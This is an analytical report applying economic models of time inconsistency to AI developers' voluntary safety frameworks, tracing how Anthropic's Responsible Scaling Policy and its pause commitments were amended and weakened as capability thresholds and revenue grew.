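# Time inconsistency of AI safety commitments near capability thresholds

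## What developers promise, and why the promise gets harder to keep

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for handling severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer describes levels of ability it would regard as dangerous (capability thresholds) and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches one. Most of these promises are voluntary. The developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can usually rewrite the policy.

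Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the planner's best option when announced but no longer the same planner's best option when it falls due. Developers' promises to stop at a dangerous capability have this problem. A developer gives up little by making the promise while the capability is far off, but has to give up a lot to keep it when the capability arrives, which is also when the promise matters most.

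Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models until Anthropic had measures in place that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic conceded at the launch that it would have to pause training for a time if its models outran its safety work. The promise was easy to keep at first. Anthropic had to run tests and write up the results, but as late as October 2024, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the models under its ordinary protections had not reached any harmful threshold, so there was nothing to pause.

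Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Also in November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, the point at which AI replaces the company's researchers or dramatically accelerates AI progress. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

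The 2023 promise no longer stood when that day came, because Anthropic had removed its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026. Amodei presented the six weeks as a voluntary step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry should slow down. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is also a conditional promise but specifies no threshold.

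### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Grouped by function, the elements it counts are these:

| Part | What the developer writes down | Policies that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
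| Thresholds | The abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Evaluations | How to draw out a model's full abilities in testing | 7 |
| | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Safeguards | Protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft | 11 |
| | Limits on what users can do with the model | 12 |
| Consequences | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
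| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Oversight | Who checks that the developer follows the policy | 12 |
| Amendment | How the developer will update the policy | 12 |

All twelve developers provided for changing their policy. Only eight stated conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

These counts show whether a policy includes a component, but they are a poor guide to how strongly it binds the developer. METR credits xAI with thresholds, although xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" them. Meta wrote that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and during development for models at "Critical", whether or not it plans to release them. Naver and NVIDIA list conditions for a halt but, by METR's reckoning, define no capability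 threshold that would trigger one.

### From a test result to a consequence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, gave the logic that connects these parts its usual name in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He proposed that developers commit to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying deployment or development until they are. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

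Conditional commitments let people who disagree about how near the danger is agree on what to do if it comes. A sceptic who expects no dangerous model for twenty years gives up nothing by signing. This is a real merit, and it probably explains much of why the idea spread so quickly. It also makes the promise hard to keep, because the whole sacrifice comes once the condition is met, and by then the sceptic has a great deal to lose.

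Governments helped spread this kind of commitment. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a framework, to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The last clause is about as strong as a voluntary promise gets, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments contain no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework.

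Anthropic's pre-2026 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how one such commitment was meant to work. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this threshold covered how much the model helped novices, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

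Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed release in two cases. In the first, the model was far enough from the threshold for ordinary protections to suffice. In the second, the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic had put a stronger set of safeguards, ASL-3, in place, and a further assessment had confirmed that the model did not need anything stronger. ASL-3 includes automatic filters that block dangerous answers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights. If Anthropic needed these safeguards but did not have them ready, it had to take interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model and stop training models of equal or greater ability until its security had caught up.

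Anthropic had to meet the commitment in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not need to consider a pause. A crossing is a date, such as this one, on which a developer says that a model has reached a threshold or that it can no longer rule this out.

Every step in this chain depends on someone's judgement. Staff decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and what distance from the threshold is "sufficient". A developer can therefore loosen the commitment without changing its headline, by redefining the threshold, changing the tests, thinning the safeguards or softening the consequence. In this report, an amendment is any change to the text, and a weakening is a change that narrows, loosens or removes something the developer had promised, or moves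 it out of the framework. The judgements are also hardest near the threshold, where the evidence is most open to interpretation and the developer has the most to gain from interpreting it one way. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its automated-research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Houses on the flood plain

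*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the standard illustration of time inconsistency. A government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, because protecting the houses would cost more than the site is worth, so it announces that it will build no levees for anyone who settles there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would never have to leave anyone unprotected. But once families live there, leaving them to the flood is worse than paying for a levee, and a government that cares about its citizens will pay. People foresee this and build on the flood plain, so the government ends up paying for a levee to protect houses it never wanted there.

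The government in this story need not be weak or act in bad faith. Its aims stay the same, it learns nothing new, and each decision is sound when considered separately. The problem arises because it is free to choose again. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a policymaker can do better by following a fixed rule, in this case a law against building on the flood plain, than by deciding afresh each time.

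A developer's rivals, investors, customers and staff act on what they expect it to do when a model nears a capability threshold. If they expect it to amend its safety framework, rivals have no reason to hold back, investors value the company as if the next model will arrive on schedule, and managers can assign their best engineers to other work instead of finishing expensive safeguards early. When the model does approach the threshold, the safeguards are late and a great deal of money depends on the release. Keeping the promise then costs more than it would have if everyone had believed it, which makes an amendment more likely.

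So far this is an argument rather than evidence, but Anthropic's own account of its policy fits it. Anthropic says one success of its RSP was that it acted as a "forcing function", making the company prepare safeguards that competitive and commercial priorities would otherwise have crowded out. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and promises to try not to lower goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That promise suggests the company feels pressure to lower them.

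The analogy is limited because Kydland and Prescott's government learns nothing between the announcement and the flood, whereas an AI developer learns a good deal between versions of its framework. It may find that a test measures the wrong thing, or that a promised safeguard does not work. Changing a plan for such reasons is sensible, and a framework that its developer could never change would soon become a bad one.

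Anthropic defends its February 2026 rewrite on similar grounds. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, the total risk from all developers is what matters, so a company should not make promises about its own models without regard to what the others do. The argument is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have made it then, and the company says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". By 2026, Anthropic knew more about its competitors and governments, and it was also closer to the point where keeping its commitments would be hard. Outsiders cannot tell from its published reasons how much each change influenced the rewrite.

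The timing and direction of an amendment are clues to why a developer made it. A developer that has learned something new could amend its policy at any time, and could tighten it as easily as loosen it. One that amends because its promise has become burdensome will loosen the policy as it nears a capability threshold.

A developer that gives in also loses something, and a formal model can weigh that loss against the gain from amending. Part of the loss may be staff. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once those candidates told them so. He is not a neutral source, but if he is even roughly right, a developer that drops such a practice risks losing people it cannot easily replace.

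### Who can change the text

Under the current version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The Board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect members of the Board. Anthropic then publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

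"On or before" means that an amendment can take effect the day it is published, with no advance notice. Anthropic may release a model under a text that the public first saw that morning. The same rule applies to spelling corrections and to the removal of safeguards, whether the company is years from the nearest capability threshold or has already passed it.

The people who can propose changes to the policy are also close to the commercial cost of keeping it. The chief executive answers for the company's commercial position. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, decides how to interpret the policy, and proposes updates to it. The Trust has no veto over changes to the policy, which is odd because the same document requires its approval for other decisions. It must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and any report on a model's risks in which Anthropic's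 case for going ahead depends heavily on how its risks compare with those of other developers. The Board need only consult the trustees before removing the requirement that they approve such reports.

The checks on staff conduct do not fill the gap. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, protects them from retaliation and sends the Board a quarterly report. But an amendment that the Board has properly approved is not a breach, so this channel does not cover changes to the promise itself. The law goes somewhat further, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. However, Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that exceed or differ from what the RSP covers.

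Anthropic has amended the RSP increasingly often, publishing four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the recent changes tightened the policy, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the Trust its say over outside reviewers. A complete rewrite also needs corrections, so the run of small revisions that followed proves little on its own. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company told investors it was considering another update, meant to preserve human control over the development of its models, when the automated-research threshold came close that autumn.

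People who rely on these commitments, or want to write better ones, need to know whether developers amend their frameworks, and weaken them, more often around the time a model crosses a capability threshold than at other times. They also need to know which ways of wording a commitment, or of giving the decision to someone else, still work when developers have more to lose by keeping it.

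## Working out when amending becomes tempting

If developers weaken their frameworks because keeping them has become burdensome, they should do so at predictable times. Predicting those times requires comparing what a developer gains by amending with what it loses. Economists developed a method for this kind of comparison in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why governments that promise low inflation so often deliver high inflation, and most of it applies to promises about AI.

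### Why the best plan unravels

Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if the planner's policy in every period is the best one available at that point, taking as given what people have already done and assuming that the planner will choose later policies the same way. They needed only two periods to prove that the best plan usually fails this test. On the flood plain, people decide in period one whether to build (x₁). In period two the government decides how much to spend on levees (p₂), and people respond (x₂). Social welfare, S, depends on all these choices, and the government wants it to be as large as possible. Once period two arrives, the government adjusts levee spending until a small further change no longer helps:

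∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The left-hand side adds the direct effect of levee spending on welfare to its effect through what people do in period two. A government that could fix the levee budget before anyone built would add another term to that side:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the effect of an expected levee on people's decisions to build, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. By period two the houses are standing and the levee budget can no longer change where people built, so the government drops the term. Its plan then differs from the one it would have fixed in advance, unless people ignored its future policy when they built or their building had no effect on welfare.

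For an AI developer, x₁ is what other people do while the dangerous capability is still far off. Researchers choose an employer, legislators decide whether to regulate, and rivals decide whether to copy the policy. The pause is p₂. When it is due, people have already made those decisions, and a developer weighing the pause on its current merits leaves out how the promise to pause affected them.

Kydland and Prescott write that their result "is not due to myopia", because the planner takes the whole future into account at each step. The result does not depend on a conflict between government and citizens either, according to the Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004).

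A promise does not have to be rigid to count as a rule. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can make each decision depend on what people later observe, and the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* likewise explains that a rule may set different responses for different circumstances. An if-then commitment is a rule of this kind, provided that it binds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only at significant cost. A developer that can rewrite its framework with same-day effect can abandon its promise, so the promise meets this definition only if abandoning it carries a significant cost.

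### The temptation to inflate

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out that cost for a government that sets inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the government a loss to minimise in each period:

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages or bought government bonds. The number a measures how much inflation hurts. Because π is squared, doubling inflation quadruples the harm. The number b measures what the government gains from each point of unexpected inflation, which lowers unemployment for a while and shrinks the real value of public debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that one surprise point would have cut the real value of the roughly $1tn the United States government owed in 1981 by about $10bn.

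When the government acts, people have already formed their expectations, so πᵉ is fixed. One more point of inflation does aπ of harm and b of good, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. This rate doesn't depend on πᵉ, so the government inflates by the same amount whether or not people believed its promise of zero inflation.

The table shows the loss for each combination of belief and action, with an example in which a = 1 and b = 4.

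| What people expect | What the government does | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation | Inflates by b/a | −b²/2a | −8 |
| Zero inflation | Keeps inflation at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Inflation of b/a | Inflates by b/a | b²/2a | 8 |
| Inflation of b/a | Keeps inflation at zero | b²/a | 16 |

If people believe a government's promise of low inflation, the government can gain b²/2a by breaking it once. People who understand this stop believing the promise, and the country ends up with 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8, without the gain from surprise inflation. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been bound to its promise. But the government does worst of all if it keeps its promise when people expect inflation, so it has no reason to do so.

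As on the flood plain, the government's aims never change, so a and b are the same in every row. But its promise can influence people's expectations only before they form them.

Reputation can partly solve this problem, because governments set inflation repeatedly. In Barro and Gordon's model, if a government breaks its promise this year, the public expects inflation of b/a next year and then trusts the government again. The punishment is a loss of b²/2a next year instead of zero, which the government discounts by a factor q, where q is less than one. Barro and Gordon call the gain from breaking the promise the temptation, and the discounted punishment the enforcement. A promise holds only if enforcement is at least as large as temptation. A promise of zero inflation fails because its enforcement, q × b²/2a, is smaller than its temptation, b²/2a.

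A government that cannot credibly promise the ideal inflation rate can still keep a weaker promise. The lowest rate it can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). If b/a is 4 per cent, a patient government with q = 0.9 can credibly promise about 0.2 per cent, but one with q = 0.5 can go no lower than about 1.3 per cent. Making the weaker promise is more honest and more effective than promising the ideal rate.

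The result depends on how long people withhold their trust after a broken promise. If they withheld it for two years, the punishment would be (q + q²) × b²/2a, and the promise of zero inflation would hold for any q above about 0.62. Barro and Gordon point out that the punishment cannot last zero periods, because a government that could restore its reputation at once would lose nothing by cheating. Their model does not determine how long the distrust will last, and nobody knows how long it would last for AI developers either.

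### From inflation to a pause

A safety promise benefits a developer early. It helps the developer hire people who care about safety, earns customers' trust, may persuade regulators to wait, and may lead rivals to adopt something similar. The drawback comes later, if a model crosses the capability threshold before the promised safeguards are ready and the developer has to delay.

Let D be the cost of that delay to the developer. Let H be the harm that the developer spares itself by waiting, such as lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its name after an accident. The temptation is D − H, and it corresponds to the b²/2a that a cheating government gains. Let C be the credibility cost, meaning what the developer loses in trust, staff, customers or legal standing if it amends or breaks the promise. The developer keeps its promise if

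C + H ≥ D

H covers only harm that falls on the developer, or that it cares about enough to count as its own. A catastrophe would hurt mostly other people, so a developer that weighed only its own losses would pause too rarely even if it never broke a promise. Pausing may also do little to reduce those losses, because it prevents the developer's own accidents but not its rivals'. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

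The growth of D is easiest to see at Anthropic. The table assumes, for illustration, that a three-month pause costs a developer a fifth of the revenue it would have earned in those months. It applies this to Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Annual run rate | Three months' revenue | Illustrative cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1bn | $0.25bn | $0.05bn |
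| February 2026 | $14bn | $3.5bn | $0.7bn |
| July 2026 | $65bn | $16.25bn | $3.25bn |
| 31 October 2026 | $81bn | $20.25bn | $4.05bn |

The first two run rates are Anthropic's own announcements. The July figure comes from one unnamed source, though an analyst's remark in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* implies about the same number. The October figure comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can inflate the total. Revenue under standard accounting rules is a steadier guide. It was $1.382bn in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.956bn in the third quarter of 2026. On that measure the same pause would have cost $0.28bn in 2025 and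 $3.39bn a year later, about twelve times as much.

A fifth is a guess, and the true share depends on what the pause covers. Anthropic might lose less at first if it stopped training but kept selling its current models, and it would lose more if it had to withdraw a model. But even a pause in training would probably hurt soon. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

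Lost sales would also cut deeply into profit. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417bn for chips and servers, according to Yeni Safak, and owes the money however business goes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* likewise says that revenue rises and falls with customers' use while many infrastructure costs stay fixed. A fifth of third-quarter revenue is more than the $2.463bn Anthropic reported that quarter in adjusted operating income, its own preferred measure of profit.

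Anthropic could still afford the pause. Asianet News' *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* put its cash and short-term investments at $131.7bn in June 2026, enough to cover $3.4bn nearly forty times. Shareholders might be the harder constraint. At the price range in its November filing, Anthropic's shares would be worth between $916bn and $1.02tn, so a delay that lowered the price by one per cent would cost shareholders about $10bn, several times the lost sales.

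### Whether credibility grows as fast as revenue

A more capable model brings in more money and is closer to a dangerous threshold, so delay tends to cost the most when the promise takes effect. This is the central argument, but it is incomplete. In Barro and Gordon's model, a permanently higher b increases enforcement along with temptation, because a government that gains more from surprise inflation also loses more when people distrust it. A larger developer might likewise have a more valuable reputation. If C grew as fast as D, growth alone would not make a developer break its promise.

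C may grow, because Anthropic warned investors that a failure to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, and a larger brand has more value to lose. However, much of the new revenue comes from companies that buy a tool for writing software, and they may care little about the wording of a framework. Anthropic's revenue also rose by about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, even though the company had dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026. Revenue might have grown faster otherwise, but any customer backlash was too small to show in the sales figures. Staff and regulators may have reacted more strongly, but the effect on revenue would not show for some time.

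If a government sees this year's b before it acts, its gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation depends on this year's b, while the punishment depends on b in later years. A sudden rise in this year's b therefore increases the temptation without strengthening the enforcement. Barro and Gordon give wars and recessions as examples of such periods. A developer about to release a model that would put it ahead of its rivals is in a similar position, because a few months' delay would hurt it far more then than in an ordinary year.

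The future may also count for less near the threshold. Barro and Gordon note that reputation stops working if everyone knows when the game will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so the government cheats then. People expect this whatever the government does earlier, so they cannot punish cheating in the period before either, and the promise unravels back to the start. If the end is likely but not certain, the effect is the same as a lower q. A developer might expect AI to automate its research, and expect the first company to reach that point to stay ahead permanently. It would then see crossing the threshold as close to a last period. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not reach that point. This is one commentator's interpretation, but a company that believed the claim would have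 little reason to care what outsiders thought of it two years later.

This also means that a developer's record of keeping a promise to pause when doing so was easy is weak evidence of what it will do when the pause would cost billions. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government can earn trust in ordinary times by holding inflation below what people expected, even if that causes a recession, and then use that trust in an emergency. It gains credibility because it accepts a loss, whereas a developer gives up almost nothing by keeping its promise while no model is near the threshold.

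### When the pressure should peak

A developer loses much more credibility if it removes a promised pause just after a model reaches the threshold than if it does so just before. Staff and journalists will call the later change a breach, whereas the developer can call the earlier one an update, and outsiders will find that hard to dispute.

If the developer amends far in advance, though, it gives up the promise's remaining benefits for hiring and goodwill to avoid a burden that is still years away. These two considerations push the developer's best time to amend towards the period just before it crosses the threshold.

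This example uses invented numbers and ignores interest. Suppose that the temptation at the crossing is $3bn and that the promise brings the developer $0.1bn a month for as long as it stands. An amendment costs $0.5bn in credibility if outsiders see it as an update and $4bn if they see it as a breach. The example has two cases, one in which outsiders cannot tell that a crossing is coming and one in which they can and become more suspicious as it gets closer.

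| Date of amendment | Benefits given up | Credibility cost, crossing hidden | Net gain | Credibility cost, crossing visible | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 months before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 months before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 month before | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| After the crossing | 0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

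A developer does best to amend its commitment just before crossing the threshold if outsiders can't see the crossing coming, and about six months before if they can. Uncertainty about the timing also favors amending earlier, since a developer that waits another month may find that its next model has already crossed the threshold. We should therefore expect commitments to be weakened mostly during the approach to a threshold, and rarely after the crossing or in the years before the approach.

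That prediction applies only where the developer would otherwise have to wait. If the safeguards are ready, D is close to zero and the developer has no delay to avoid, as was the case for Anthropic when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Weakening amendments should therefore cluster before thresholds whose safeguards are late or impossible to build. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in amendments that tighten a policy.

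The developer also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it might respond to the pressure by relaxing that judgement instead of amending the text. Counting amendments would then understate the problem, and someone checking the record needs to look at how developers redefined and interpreted thresholds as well as what they deleted.

### Four other reasons a developer might amend

If developers tended to weaken their commitments shortly before crossing capability thresholds, that would fit time inconsistency, but at least four other explanations are worth considering. Each leads to somewhat different predictions.

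One cause is present bias, the tendency to weigh immediate costs and benefits too heavily. A person might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) is the classic analysis of people who abandon their plans because their preferences shift as the date approaches. A company can behave like this if its managers expect to be judged on the next quarter. Because the bias is internal to the developer, it should also cause lapses in tasks that no outsider relied on, such as internal deadlines for safety research. A developer that recognised the bias in itself would also welcome arrangements that bound it to its plans.

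Developers also learn between versions of a framework, and some of what they learn is a good reason to change it. Kydland and Prescott's point about plans that depend on later observations helps identify which discoveries qualify. If a developer could foresee what it might learn, it could have written its response into the original promise, for example by naming the test result that would end a pause. Only a discovery it could not foresee justifies a rewrite. If changes reflect real learning, they should tighten policies as often as they loosen them, and the developer should be able to point to evidence of what it learned. It should also make the same changes when a delay would do it no harm.

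The simplest explanation is that the developer misjudged how much keeping its promise would cost. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post, notes that Anthropic was worth around $4bn when it first promised to pause. At the price range in the November filing, it would be worth roughly 250 times as much. The post attributes the broken promise to this rising price, but the same facts fit equally well with an honest mistake by a company that never imagined pausing at such a size. A developer that made this mistake would not have made the promise had it known the true cost, whereas a time-inconsistent developer would have made it anyway for the early benefits. A developer that has corrected its mistake should make promises that cost less to keep, and then keep them, so a second weakening as the next threshold approaches would count against this explanation.

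The last is a collective action problem with rivals. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each does better by carrying on whatever the other decides, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the resulting puzzle of developers publicly committing to safety while the race between them speeds up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Developers think in these terms. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and version 3.0 of its policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

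Pressure from rivals is easy to confuse with time inconsistency because either can lead a developer to abandon a promise when it becomes hard to keep. But a developer with no rivals could still be time-inconsistent, as Kydland and Prescott's government was. In the two-developer example, pausing alone was a bad choice from the beginning, but the promise had no downside until a pause was due. If rivals are the main cause, developers should weaken their commitments after rivals release models or weaken their own commitments, and should stop doing so once a law binds everyone.

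| Explanation | When weakenings should come | What should prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | During the approach, if safeguards are late | A higher cost of amending, or someone else deciding |
| Present bias | Just before any painful deadline, public or internal | Arrangements that tie the developer's hands early |
| Learning about risk | After new evidence, with tightening as likely as loosening | Nothing, and nothing should if the evidence is good |
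| Misjudged cost | When the true cost becomes clear, near a threshold or not | Better forecasts before promising |
| Collective action | After rivals advance or loosen their own policies | Rules that bind every developer |

The dates of amendments can rule out some of these but will rarely single one out, because capability, revenue and competition have risen together and a single rewrite can have several causes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, had a similar difficulty comparing six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight was under more strain where the AI was more capable, but Rost could not tell whether capability caused the strain or whether the most capable systems happened to have the weakest institutions.

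The reason developers amend a commitment matters most to someone trying to write a better one. A fine for amending would help against time inconsistency. It would do harm if developers were amending mostly because they had learned something new, and in a collective action problem it would penalise the careful company while its rivals went ahead. When these causes are mixed, an escape clause that carries a penalty when invoked, or an outside body that decides when to pause, may work better.

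### Where central banks are a poor guide

Barro and Gordon assume a large public whose members each forecast inflation, taking everyone else's forecast as given, and are too small to bargain with the government. An AI developer deals with a few parties that are big enough to negotiate, make threats and strike deals. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. A few rivals watch every release, and a government can threaten it with legislation. A promise to these parties is therefore closer to a contract between large firms. It is easier to enforce if one of them wants it kept, but also easier to waive quietly if none does.

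The groups whose trust a developer needs may also want different things. In the model, everybody loses trust together when the government cheats. After a developer weakens its framework, safety researchers might leave while shareholders welcome the change. How much the lost credibility hurts the developer then depends on which group it most needs at the time, and a company about to sell shares needs investors.

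Governments publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can compare them with what was promised. Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for a model's distance from a capability threshold, so outsiders may never learn that a promise has come due. Barro and Gordon consider a somewhat similar case, in which inflation depends partly on events the government cannot control and people cannot fully separate those events from the government's choices. People then stop trusting the government whenever inflation passes some level, and sometimes punish it for bad luck. Because mistaken punishment does harm, punishments should probably end after a time. Similarly, outsiders who cannot tell an AI developer's honest update from an evasion will sometimes punish the honest developer and let the evasive one off. A developer that expects to be doubted either way has less reason to behave well.

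Like the flood-plain example, Barro and Gordon's model leaves out the possibility of sincerely discovering that a commitment was badly specified. The government in the model may not know how much it will gain from surprise inflation next year, but it knows the range of possible gains and can plan for each. A central bank that abandoned its inflation target could hardly claim to have discovered that it had misunderstood what prices are. An AI developer can truthfully say that its threshold described the wrong thing, but a developer that no longer wants to be bound by its threshold can make the same claim.

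## Checking Anthropic's amendments from 2023 to February 2026

A developer can give the same reasons for a sincere correction and for an evasion, so an amendment's date, its direction and the state of the safeguards at the time are better evidence of motive than the stated reasons. Anthropic is the natural developer to check first because it has amended its framework for longer than any other and publishes a log of its reasons.

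### September 2023: the original promise

Under version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its current model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

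In its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, calls this pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and says Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Several smaller promises supported the main one. Anthropic would test a model after each fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. It would write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would judge how dangerous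 its own model was without counting what rivals' models could already do. It wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

Anthropic also required Board approval for changes to the policy, as it still does, and had to record each change in the document before acting on it. If a model crossed a test's threshold before the safeguards were ready, training had to stop. Anthropic could then decide that the test had been too cautious, but it had to amend the policy before resuming training, so an amendment made under pressure would have caused at least some delay. It expected most changes to be small. The one case in which it said it could envisage a substantial loosening was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and it promised to consult governments first.

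Anthropic called its ASL-3 promises "difficult, binding constraints that may become relevant in the next year or two". It activated ASL-3 twenty months later, within the period it had estimated.

### October 2024: looser tests and a wider exception

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced version 2.0 as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Most of the numbers that had made the commitment precise disappeared. These are the main changes in Anthropic's changelog:

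| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous abilities | Reaching the threshold requires ASL-3 | Reaching a "checkpoint" requires more testing and faster preparation | Abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 |
| Longest gap between tests | Three months | Six months | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| Safety margin | Sixfold, in effective compute | An informal forecast of how progress will change the results | The science could not support a precise margin |
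| Effort to draw out abilities | 1% of the cost of training | Whatever a real attacker would spend | Fixed methods go out of date |
| Evidence of safety | Results on tests chosen in advance | A positive case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict |
| AI research | No separate threshold | A new threshold | Faster AI progress could outrun safety work |

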